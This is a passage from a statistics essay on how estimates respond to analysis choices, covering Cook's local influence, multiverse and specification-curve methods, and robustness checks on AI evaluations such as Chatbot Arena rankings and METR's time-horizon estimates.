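Only the equation for the intercept contains δ, and its derivative with respect to δ is −a, or −2.15. The formula then gives the slope's rate of change with respect to δ as 30 × 2.15/480 = 0.134, where 30 is the sum of the hours and 480 is the determinant of X′X.

| Penalty δ | Refitted slope | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
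| 0.1 | 0.650 | 0.651 |
| 1 | 0.728 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 0.869 | 1.979 |
| Infinite (line through zero) | 0.917 | Infinite |

The prediction is very accurate for a small penalty and useless for the full change. Rescaling the penalty doesn't solve this. The analyst could describe the same lines by s = δ/(δ + c), for some positive constant c, so that s runs from 0 for an ordinary intercept to 1 for no intercept. The predicted slope at s = 1 is then 0.638 + 0.134c, which is 0.77 if c is 1 and 1.31 if c is 5. Setting c to 2.09 gives the right answer, but choosing that value requires knowing how the slope responds to large penalties. The prediction for a large change therefore depends on the path chosen between the two specifications.

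### Cook's local influence

In *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1986) applied this derivative to model changes in general. For example, an analyst who suspects only that an observation is less precise than the others can give it a weight w below 1 instead of deleting it. This is equivalent to assuming that its error variance is 1/w times the usual one.

Cook compared two hypothetical observations with the same Cook's distance. Observation A has a leverage of 0.95 and a small residual, while B has a leverage of 0.01 and a large residual. Under the exact formula for changing an observation's weight, reducing A's weight from 1 to 0.1 moves the estimates only 31% as far as deleting A would. The same reduction for B moves them 90% as far as deleting B would. A is therefore a concern mainly if it may be a gross error, but B is also a concern if it is only imprecise.

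To measure the effect of any change ω to a model, Cook used the likelihood displacement:

LD(ω) = 2[L(θ̂) − L(θ̂_ω)]

Here L is the original model's log-likelihood, which measures how well parameter values fit the data. θ̂ is the original estimate and θ̂_ω is the estimate under the changed model. The displacement is zero at the original model and can't be negative, so its slope there is also zero. Cook therefore used its second derivative, or curvature, and found it by differentiating the estimating equation as above. For a single parameter, the curvature is twice the square of dθ/dω, with θ measured in standard errors. It is about 0.02 for observation A and 6.9 for B.

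Cook found that when ω contains many numbers, such as a weight for every observation, the most informative result was usually the direction of greatest curvature, which is the combination of small changes that moves the estimates most. A regression on 45 flocks of snow geese used an observer's estimate of each flock's size to predict the number counted from aerial photographs. The greatest curvature was 14.4, compared with 2 for the mean of any simple random sample. The corresponding weights reflected the greater scatter among large flocks, so the estimates were sensitive to the assumption of equal error variances.

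Cook also made small changes to the explanatory variables. In a set of 16 chemical measurements, changing only the mole ratio identified its value in observation 13 as influential. Deletion could have identified observation 13, but not which of its values was influential. In the US employment data from Cook's 1977 paper, rounding errors in the last digit could change all but the first significant digit of the coefficients. But the greatest curvature was only 0.18, because the coefficients were so uncertain that these changes hardly affected the fit.

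In the discussion printed with Cook's paper, R. M. Loynes pointed out that the curvature depends on how the weight is written. If the analyst writes it as (1 + ω)/2 instead of ω, the possible models near the original are the same, but the curvature falls to a quarter of its previous value. Loynes concluded that the curvature has no obvious scale, and doubted that 2 was always the right reference value. The arbitrary constant c in the intercept example causes the same difficulty. A derivative is easiest to interpret when δ has natural units, because the reader can then judge whether a change of a given size is plausible.

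Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro later used the same approach in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments* (2017). Many economic estimators choose parameters that bring a set of sample averages, called moments, as close to zero as possible. They assume that the corresponding population averages are exactly zero at the true parameters. If one of these assumptions is slightly wrong, the resulting bias in a large sample is approximately

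−(G′WG)⁻¹G′W × (the amounts by which the population averages differ from zero)

where G is the derivative of the moments with respect to the parameters and W is the matrix of weights on the moments. When there are as many moments as parameters, W cancels and this becomes −G⁻¹, which is the formula above with δ as the size of the violation.

For the tutoring slope, least squares assumes that hours are uncorrelated with other influences on a pupil's gain, such as motivation. If the covariance between hours and those influences is v, the slope is too high by v/13.3, where 13.3 is the variance of hours. A reader who thinks v is about 2 would subtract 0.15 from the slope. The corrected slope would be zero if v were 8.5. Readers can't estimate v from the data, but those who disagree about it can use the formula to calculate the slope their own value implies.

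### Which choices have a derivative

Few choices in an AI evaluation work like the penalty.

| Choice | How the estimate responds | What finding the effect requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on an item | Smoothly | Stored labels |
| Strength of a penalty in the statistical model | Smoothly | Stored labels |
| Blend of two judges' labels | Smoothly, and in a straight line if the estimate is a rate | Labels from both judges |
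| Cut-off on a judge's 1-to-5 score | In steps | Stored scores |
| Sampling temperature | Usually smoothly, on average | New model runs and scoring |
| A different judge | In one jump | New scoring |
| A different prompt format or scaffold | In one jump | New model runs and scoring |

Although a cut-off is a number, the derivative of the estimate with respect to it is useless for predicting the effect of changing it. If the judge gives whole-number scores and the evaluator counts 4 or above as harmful, lowering the cut-off to 3.5 changes nothing, while lowering it to 3 may reclassify many responses at once. A derivative doesn't help with replacing a prompt format or scaffold either, because there are no useful intermediate stages between the old version and the new one.

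An evaluator can make a change of judge continuous by blending the two judges' labels, with a weight of δ on the new judge's labels and 1 − δ on the old judge's. This doesn't reduce the scoring needed, because the estimate's derivative with respect to δ depends on the new judge's labels, and an evaluator who has those can compute the result under the new judge directly. The blend is useful for finding how much weight the new judge needs before the conclusion changes.

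Even for smooth choices, the derivative describes only what happens close to the original specification. For this reason, Broderick and colleagues recommend global sensitivity checks, such as Leamer's, alongside their data-dropping method.

### Running the alternatives

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, distinguished sampling uncertainty from uncertainty about the specification, which doesn't shrink as data accumulate. In his example, a room of volunteers measures a coin with rulers, and their average is 1.325 millimetres with a standard error of 0.013. Filling three more rooms would halve the standard error but would not reduce errors that all the rulers share, so Leamer recommended switching to a micrometer. He also complained that economists fitted many models, perhaps thousands, and published the ones they liked. Standard errors and significance tests lose their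 usual meaning after such a search.

Extreme bounds analysis reports a range of estimates instead of a single estimate from a preferred model. The researcher first decides which explanatory variables belong in the regression and which are doubtful. The method then finds the smallest and largest estimates of the coefficient of interest that can be obtained by dropping doubtful variables or fixing linear combinations of their coefficients at zero. If these bounds are very far apart or lie on both sides of zero, the researcher calls the estimate fragile.

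McAleer and Pagan (1985), in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, showed that these bounds depend only on the F-statistic for deleting variables, a standard measure of how much a group of variables improves the fit. They concluded that the bounds add nothing to traditional methods, and argued that the analysis is arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. For example, a researcher who wants a narrow range can declare few variables doubtful.

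More recent methods vary other choices too. Steegen and co-authors introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 as a way to repeat an analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. Researchers now apply the name to choices about the statistical model as well. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps:

1. List the decisions that could have gone differently.
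2. Find legitimate alternatives for each decision.
3. Combine the alternatives and remove combinations that are implausible or invalid.
4. Run the analysis for every remaining combination.

They applied these steps to a study of whether countries that trade more with China publish more news about it. They varied six decisions, including the keywords that identified an article as being about China and the minimum number of articles per news outlet. All 144 combinations gave a positive estimate, and most of the intervals excluded zero. Such an analysis can also show which combinations make the software fail. Published papers seldom mention these failures.

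A small multiverse for the tutoring data has two decisions, whether to include an intercept and whether to exclude pupil A. The table shows the four slopes.

| | With an intercept | Through zero |
|---|---|---|
| All six pupils | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Without pupil A | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Removing the intercept adds 0.28 to the slope and dropping pupil A adds 0.17, so the sum of the two effects predicts a slope of 1.09 when both changes are made, but the refit gives 0.90. Pupil A had only one hour of tutoring and has a leverage of 0.37 when the line has an intercept, but almost none when the line must pass through zero. This interaction can't be seen by making either change alone.

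Simonsohn and co-authors proposed specification curve analysis in 2020. The researcher selects specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, and plots their estimates from smallest to largest. A panel underneath shows which choices produced each estimate. The researcher then tests all the specifications together, commonly by shuffling the data to remove any true effect, rerunning the whole set many times, and counting how often the median estimate is as extreme as the real one. This test accounts for the estimates not being independent, since they all come from the same data.

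Simonsohn and co-authors tested a 2014 claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They ran 1,728 specifications and found that the result depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

### The range or the decisive choice

Leamer wanted the smallest and largest estimates. Simonsohn and co-authors wanted both to identify the choices that matter and to draw one overall inference. Steegen and co-authors didn't intend a multiverse to produce a single summary number, although they suggested ways to calculate one. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, call such an approach estimate-centric if it treats the estimates as meaningful on their own, and specification-centric if it interprets each estimate together with the choices behind it. They cite a 2026 review by Modrák, which found that about a quarter of multiverse analyses were estimate-centric.

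The dispute became prominent when Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications of political science models. They counted how many estimates were significant in each direction and concluded that research in the field lacked robustness. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, some because they violated the assumptions of regression. The estimates became more stable after Auspurg removed most of these specifications. Ganslmeier and Vlandas then emphasised that their method lets researchers identify which assumptions and decisions matter most. Linde and colleagues regard this emphasis as much closer to the specification-centric position.

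Counting specifications is the weakest way to summarise a multiverse. How often an estimate appears depends on which options the researcher included, so the most common estimate is not necessarily the most likely to be true. In one multiverse from a 2026 study by Gao and Xiao, 30% of the specifications supported the published conclusion. The more useful finding is that the conclusion depends on how one defines the outcome, since 58% of specifications supported it with the published definition and 2% with the alternative. Doubling the number of specifications with the published definition would have raised the overall figure to about 39% without any new evidence.

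A range doesn't depend on how often each estimate occurs, but one unreasonable specification can widen it greatly. To decide what to investigate next, readers also need to know which choices are decisive, and standard methods can miss them. In one such method, analysts regress the estimates on the choices and report a separate effect for each choice. Linde and colleagues point out that this assumes the effects add up, so it misses interactions like the one in the tutoring data. They propose fitting a decision tree and pruning it to leave the most important choices and combinations.

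### Who picks the defensible set

Del Giudice and Gangestad warn that a multiverse can become an analytic "black hole" if researchers don't justify the alternatives they include. Researchers can make a sound result look fragile by adding unreasonable specifications, or hide a result's fragility by leaving out reasonable ones. Publishing the list of specifications before seeing any results reduces the scope for such manipulation, but researchers still have to choose the list.

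Several research groups have recently asked AI agents to generate alternative specifications. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, first adapted an experiment in which 164 finance teams spent about 27 person-years testing six hypotheses on shared data. They gave a similar task to 150 Claude agents, using trading data for an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The experiment with agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

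The agents disagreed too, mostly because they made a few choices differently. When asked how trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in their answers. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it on many measures, but mostly because the agents imitated those reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

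Gao and Xiao then designed a system that divides the work among agents. One agent reads a published study's data and code and lists alternative choices. Another rates those choices as valid, questionable or invalid and picks the significance test, before anyone has seen an estimate. A third writes the code for the resulting specifications, and a fourth reviews it. They ran the system on ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper, and obtained 1,755 estimates. In the table, a specification supports the conclusion if its estimate has the published sign and is significant at the 5% level.

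| Paper | Specifications | Same sign | Support the conclusion | Main source of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Computing standard errors at the level where treatment was assigned |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Excluding already-treated units from the comparison group |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | A test that redraws the random assignment |
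| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | A placebo test, which looks for an effect before treatment |

Across the ten papers, the estimate's sign usually held, but its significance often didn't. Five papers made explicit claims about robustness or diagnostic checks that their own data didn't support. High support across specifications can also mislead. In Paper J, 90 of the 91 supporting specifications also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

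Agents built on different models can disagree about which specifications are defensible. Gao and Xiao had a model from another company repeat the whole process. The two systems gave the same rating to 66% of the options that both had listed, and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. For paper H, the second model chose a different significance test, and support rose from 0% to 38%. For another paper, the second model never proposed controlling for a trend that already differed between the groups, and support rose from 10% to 46%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models.

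Even a combined list can omit options that people would use. In the trading experiment, 58% of the human teams estimated relative changes from year to year, but none of the 150 agents did. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes another study, by Bertran and co-authors, in which the AI model and its assigned persona influenced the conclusions, even among methodologically sound analyses. About a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from those analyses didn't fit the researchers' list of categories. ForkSCOPE tries to avoid such omissions by extracting the choices from the agents' code and reports, and leaves a person to decide which are acceptable.

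### Two models, two judges and a scaffold

In an invented example, an evaluator gives the same 400 harmful requests to models A and B. Judge 1 labels only A's response harmful on 14 requests, only B's on 6, and both on another 6. The harmful-response rates are therefore 5.0% for A and 3.0% for B, a gap of 2.0 percentage points.

A's label minus B's is +1 on 14 items, −1 on 6 and 0 on the other 380. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.223, so the standard error of their mean is 0.223/√400, or about 1.1 points. The 2-point gap between A and B is 1.8 standard errors from zero, so its sign was uncertain before any robustness check.

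Dropping eight of the 14 items on which only A was harmful removes the gap, and dropping nine reverses it to −0.26 points. Because the estimate is a simple average, sorting the items by their difference gives the exact minimum number that must be dropped to reverse the gap. Describing the nine items as 2.25% of the data makes the result sound more fragile than it is, because the models differed on only 20 items, including these nine.

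Judge 2 then labels the same responses and finds a gap of −1.0 points, so B now looks worse. If the evaluator gives judge 2's labels a weight of δ, the estimating equation is

Σ[(1 − δ)dᵢ₁ + δdᵢ₂ − θ] = 0

where dᵢ₁ and dᵢ₂ are the differences on item i under each judge. Under judge 1 the differences sum to 8, and under judge 2 they sum to −4, so ∂g/∂δ = −12. Since ∂g/∂θ = −400, the derivative is −12/400, or −3.0 percentage points. The blended gap is 2.0 − 3.0δ, which reaches zero when δ is two thirds. Here the linear prediction is exact. It means that B looks worse only if judge 2 gets more than two thirds of the weight, but it doesn't show how much weight judge 2 deserves. Human labels on the responses where the judges disagree would help with that.

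The evaluator also tests both models with an agent scaffold that lets them use tools. With the scaffold and judge 1, the gap is +1.0 points, so the scaffold lowers it by 1.0. If the effects of the two changes added up, using the scaffold and judge 2 together would give 2.0 − 3.0 − 1.0 = −2.0. When the evaluator runs this combination, the gap is +1.5.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | +2.0 | −1.0 |
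| Agent scaffold | +1.0 | +1.5 |

The interaction is 1.5 − (−2.0) = 3.5 points, larger than either separate effect. Switching to judge 2 lowers the gap by 3.0 points without the scaffold but raises it by 0.5 with it. This could happen if the scaffold makes the models write files and run commands, and the judges treat these differently from ordinary text. No derivative calculated from the original labels could have predicted the interaction, because those labels don't cover responses produced with the scaffold.

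This comparison tests additivity, so it needs the original result, the result of each change alone and the result of both together. The four gaps aren't independent, because they all use the same requests and both judges label the same responses. The evaluator should therefore calculate the interaction for each item and estimate its standard error from the spread of those values. If the gaps were independent and each had a standard error of 1.1, the interaction's standard error would be 2.2, and an interaction of 3.5 points could easily be chance. Repeating the original run would show how much the gap moves from the model's random sampling alone.

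The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 specifications. Changing one choice at a time takes only 11, including the original, but can't detect interactions. Adding every pair of changes brings the total to 56, which is enough to test each pair for additivity. Many combinations need no new model runs, however, because they reuse stored responses. Two scaffolds, twelve sets of judge instructions and three aggregation rules make 72 specifications, but they need only two sets of model runs and 24 rounds of scoring. An evaluator with a limited budget should test every combination of the choices that can reuse stored responses, and use the remaining model runs to test combinations of choices that seem likely to interact, such as a scaffold and a prompt format.

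In this example, the evaluator should publish all four gaps with their standard errors and state which specification was planned as the main one. Reporting only the range, −1.0 to +2.0, would hide the interaction, and "A was worse in three of four specifications" would wrongly suggest a 75% probability that A is worse. A fair summary would be: "With judge 1 and no scaffold, A's harmful-response rate was 2.0 points higher than B's (standard error 1.1). Switching to judge 2 reversed the sign without the scaffold but not with it. Dropping nine of the 400 items also reversed the original result." The evaluator should also publish the item-level labels and list any plausible combinations that were not run, without estimating their results by adding the separate effects.

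## AI evaluation results that are themselves regressions

A harmful-response rate is a simple average, so sorting the labels is enough to find the ones that matter most. Other widely quoted AI results are coefficients of a logistic regression, or numbers calculated from them. Two examples are Chatbot Arena's ranking of language models and the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates for new models. Analysts can apply influence scores, AMIP and greedy removal to such results with almost no changes to the methods.

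### Rankings as a logistic regression

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types a request and sees answers from two unnamed AI models. The user then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each AI model has a score θ, and the probability that model i beats model j is

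P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% probability of winning, and a gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring model a 75% probability. The statistical model is a logistic regression without an intercept, and each vote is one observation. The row for a vote between models i and j has 1 in the column for i, −1 in the column for j and 0 elsewhere. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst fixes one score at zero. Chatbot Arena counts each win as two wins, and each tie as one win and one loss.

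Let y be 1 if model A won a vote and 0 if it lost, and let p be A's probability of winning according to the fitted scores. If the other models' scores stay fixed, the vote's influence on A's score is

(y − p) / (sum of p(1 − p) over all of A's votes)

Suppose model A has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent. The residual is −0.95 if A loses and 0.05 if A wins, so dropping a loss moves A's score 19 times as far as dropping a win if the other scores are held fixed. The full calculation lets those scores move too.

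Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, use these scores to check whether dropping a few votes would change the set of top k models. The set can change only if a model inside it swaps places with a model outside it. So they take these pairs one at a time, starting with the closest, apply AMIP to the gap between the two models' scores, and refit without the votes it selects, stopping at the first reversal. The dropped votes may involve any models, not only the two in the pair. On about 50,000 votes, the check took under three minutes on a personal computer.

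### Two votes out of 57,477

In a public sample of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropping two changed the top-ranked model. The leader and the runner-up were both preview versions of GPT-4. Both dropped votes were losses by the runner-up to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. (The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 started in first place.)

One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted C++ projects for a CV. When Huang and her co-authors asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it preferred GPT-4's both times. Tamara Broderick, a co-author, suggests in MIT News' *Study* that such users may have mis-clicked or not paid attention. That is possible, but the search tends to select votes with large residuals, so it would pick out upsets even if every user had voted carefully.

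The two leaders were practically tied. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the votes, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and when they dropped a random 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97% of trials. Dropping a random 1% moves an estimate by about a tenth of a standard error, so a reversal in 23% of trials implies a gap between the two models of roughly 0.07 standard errors. The 0.1% trials imply about 0.06. The full data therefore did not establish which model was better, just as the Mexican loan data did not establish the sign of the effect on profit.

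Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking based on bootstrap confidence intervals. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. The last column of the table shows how many dropped votes were enough to change which models share first place.

| Arena and judge | Votes | Dropped to change the leader | Dropped to change who shares first place |
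|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, users | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena, users | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena, users | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena, users | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) | 40 (1.67%) |
| MT-bench, experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

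Using intervals usually raises the number of votes that must be dropped to change the result, but not in Search Arena. Changing the leader there requires two models to swap places, while changing the interval-based result only requires one more interval to overlap with the leader's, and dropping 25 votes was enough for that.

The rankings are fragile partly because the top models are so close. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the Chatbot Arena runner-up, overturning the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. Removing the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63, still only 0.1% of the votes. AMIP's ceiling allows 63 deletions to reverse a lead of almost eight standard errors, so even a statistically clear lead could depend on that few votes. Rankings outside AI can be fragile too. Dropping 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking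 of NBA teams.

MT-bench was the only AI benchmark that passed the check at 1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its robustness comes from its 80 carefully written questions and its expert judges, who were mostly graduate students. But it also compares only six models, and a wide gap between the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, would also make it robust. Its votes also aren't independent, since each question received about 42 expert votes on average. The 92 votes that had to be dropped are therefore only slightly more than two questions' worth. The check drops individual votes, so it doesn't show how many whole questions would have to be dropped.

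The refits confirmed a change of leader in all nine datasets, including the two from sport. Huang and colleagues didn't try greedy removal, so AMIP may have missed smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader, because of masking. The influence score printed in their appendix has an extra factor of p(1 − p) that doesn't belong there. Neither problem affects the reversals confirmed by refits.

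The GPT-4 previews in these data date from 2023 and early 2024, and the live leaderboard has since collected far more votes on newer models. The two-vote result is therefore not evidence about today's leader, although running the same check on current data would take only minutes.

### Flipping votes, adding votes and removing models

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also reverse existing votes and add new ones. The table shows how many changes their search needed to replace the leader, up to a limit of 5% of the votes.

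| Arena and judge | Dropped | Flipped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, users | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena, users | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena, users | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 | 46 | None found |

Flipping a vote is the same as dropping it and adding its opposite. Dropping a vote removes its residual, y − p, from the estimating equation, while flipping it always changes the equation by 1. A vote between equally matched models has a residual of 0.5, so flipping it is twice as effective as dropping it. This matches the results for Vision Arena and MT-bench. Flipping a surprising loss with a residual of −0.95 is only slightly more effective than dropping it.

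Some of the larger numbers are probably too high because the search missed smaller sets of votes. Huang and colleagues replaced the WebDev leader by dropping 18 votes instead of 179, and the Chatbot Arena leader by dropping two instead of five. Differences in how the papers handle ties might explain part of the gap. The "none found" entries are also doubtful. If flipping 25 votes replaces the Vision Arena leader, then adding about 50 votes in which the runner-up beats the leader should too, and 50 votes is far below the 5% limit.

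Rankings were harder to change when a reversal had to be statistically significant. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 13 times as many changes on average when they required the promoted model's interval to lie entirely above the demoted model's. The ranking as a whole was also fairly stable. Flipping the 30 most damaging Chatbot Arena votes lowered Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, from 1 to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among 64 models changed order.

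Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its votes, 6.2% of all votes in the Chatbot Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. This happens because the regression compares two models partly through their results against shared opponents. If one score per model described users' preferences correctly, removing an opponent would only make the other scores less precise. Large changes can therefore mean either that the scores were very imprecise or that the Bradley–Terry model fits poorly, for example because some models do unusually well against particular opponents.

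### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people typically take, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It describes task difficulty rather than how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method in use for most of 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1. The suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a second and 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For the remaining tasks it uses estimates. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to its success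 rates:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each AI model. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Many tasks are variations on each other, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of 1/√(family size). A family of four then has a total weight of 2 instead of 4. For the confidence interval, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, before recalculating the weights and refitting the curve. The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

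### How one task affects the horizon

Write u for log t, η for log h, w for a task's weight and S for the observed success rate. The fitted curve solves two equations:

Σw(S − p) = 0

Σw(S − p)u = 0

A task's contribution to the fit is v = w × p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and the outcome is most uncertain. Let V be the sum of v over all tasks, ū the average of u weighted by v, and Q the sum of v(u − ū)².

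If the success rate on task i rises by a small amount d, differentiating the two equations gives two effects. The curve's log-odds at ū rise by wᵢd/V, and its steepness β changes by −wᵢd(uᵢ − ū)/Q. Extra success on a task shorter than ū therefore makes the curve steeper. Since η equals ū plus the log-odds at ū divided by β, the combined effect on the log horizon is

(wᵢd/β) × [1/V + (η − ū)(uᵢ − ū)/Q]

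Replacing d with the residual, Sᵢ − pᵢ, gives the influence score for the task's weight. That score doesn't quite predict the effect of deleting the task, because METR's weights depend on family size. Removing one task from a family of four raises the weights of the other three, so the family's total weight falls by only 13%.

The term in square brackets is negative when the horizon lies above ū and the task is short enough. Doing better on the task then lowers the horizon. Suppose a suite has five equally weighted tasks, and the fitted curve has a horizon of 8 hours and β = 1 (using natural logarithms).

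| Task length | Predicted success | Change in the horizon per extra percentage point of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | −2.7% |
| 1 hour | 89% | −0.5% |
| 2 hours | 80% | +0.6% |
| 4 hours | 67% | +1.6% |
| 8 hours | 50% | +2.7% |

In this suite ū corresponds to 3.3 hours, and extra success on any task shorter than about 1.4 hours lowers the horizon because the suite lacks long tasks. If it also had tasks of 16, 32, 64 and 256 hours, ū would equal η and the second term would be zero. An extra percentage point on any task would then raise the horizon by 0.8%.

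### Why more successes lowered a horizon

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's results. Although the altered results are strictly better, refitting the model lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The two horizons together determine the fitted curve, so these rounded figures are enough to estimate how the curve changed.

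| Task length | Predicted success, actual results | Predicted success, altered results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The curve became steeper and pivoted at about 5 hours, so the horizon, which was above the pivot, fell. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. One failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve predicts failure 0.1% of the time, but by only 3.0 if it predicts failure 5% of the time. The best fit to the actual results is therefore a shallow curve. There are no tasks over 30 hours to test whether the model succeeds on very long tasks as often as a shallow curve implies.

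METR found that the same alteration substantially lowered the horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite. The formula implies this too, because for a weaker model η is close to or below ū.

The formula also explains the effects of a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Until then, the fit included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Differentiating with respect to the size of the penalty, as for the penalised intercept in the tutoring data, shows that the log horizon changes at a rate of 2(η − ū)/Q. The penalty should therefore raise the horizons of strong models, lower those of weak ones and hardly affect those in between, which is the pattern METR reports. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

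### Changing the data and changing the specification

METR tests many other changes in its note. Most of the figures below are for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction.

| Change | Type | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the tasks at random | Sampling | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Keep only private tasks | Data | Falls 40%, to 7h 11m |
| Turn failures under 15 minutes into successes | Data | Falls about 25%, to 9h |
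| Treat every task over 8 hours as 8 hours long | Data | Falls 10–15% for recent models |
| Remove the penalty on β² | Specification | Falls up to 20% for recent models |
| Use a different curve | Specification | Falls up to 35% for recent models |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | Specification | Falls 36%, to 7h 38m |
| Remove the family weights | Specification | Changes by less than 10% |

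Keeping only private tasks removes the 34 tasks that METR has published, or 15% of the suite. For most AI models this changes the horizon by 5–10%. The large fall for Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from five public machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. A handful of tasks can therefore move the estimate by several hours even if nothing is wrong with them.

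METR didn't search for the most influential tasks, but such a search would take little computation. Greedily removing five of the 80 families takes about 390 refits, while METR already runs some 300,000 to reproduce its full analysis. So for this estimate, the derivative is more useful for explaining results than for saving computation.

METR adjusts for errors in task lengths using simulation–extrapolation. It estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. It adds more error of this kind, measures how the horizon responds and extrapolates the trend back to no error. Like the linear prediction for a large penalty, this assumes that the trend continues beyond the observed range. METR can't rule out a true reduction from 0% to 60%.

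METR also combined this adjustment with a different specification, in which all AI models share the same β. The 8h 20m figure below is calculated from the percentage change METR reports.

| | No adjustment for errors | Adjusted for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate β for each AI model | 11h 59m | 7h 38m |
| One β for all AI models | About 8h 20m | 7h 51m |

If the two changes had independent proportional effects, making both would give a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes. Refitting with both changes gives 7 hours 51 minutes, so combining the separate effects would greatly overstate the fall. METR notes more generally that adjusting for errors brings the specifications closer together.

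To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted each AI model's results on it from the other families. The curve with a shared β had the lowest error on both measures, although several others, including METR's usual one, were close. The shared-β curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon about 30% below the headline figure.

METR concludes that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly keep the estimate within its confidence interval, and that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. Both points are right for the 50% horizon, but the interval is so wide that staying inside it is a weak test. Random task sampling can move the estimate up or down, whereas almost all of the alternative analyses lower it, which suggests that 12 hours was probably too high.

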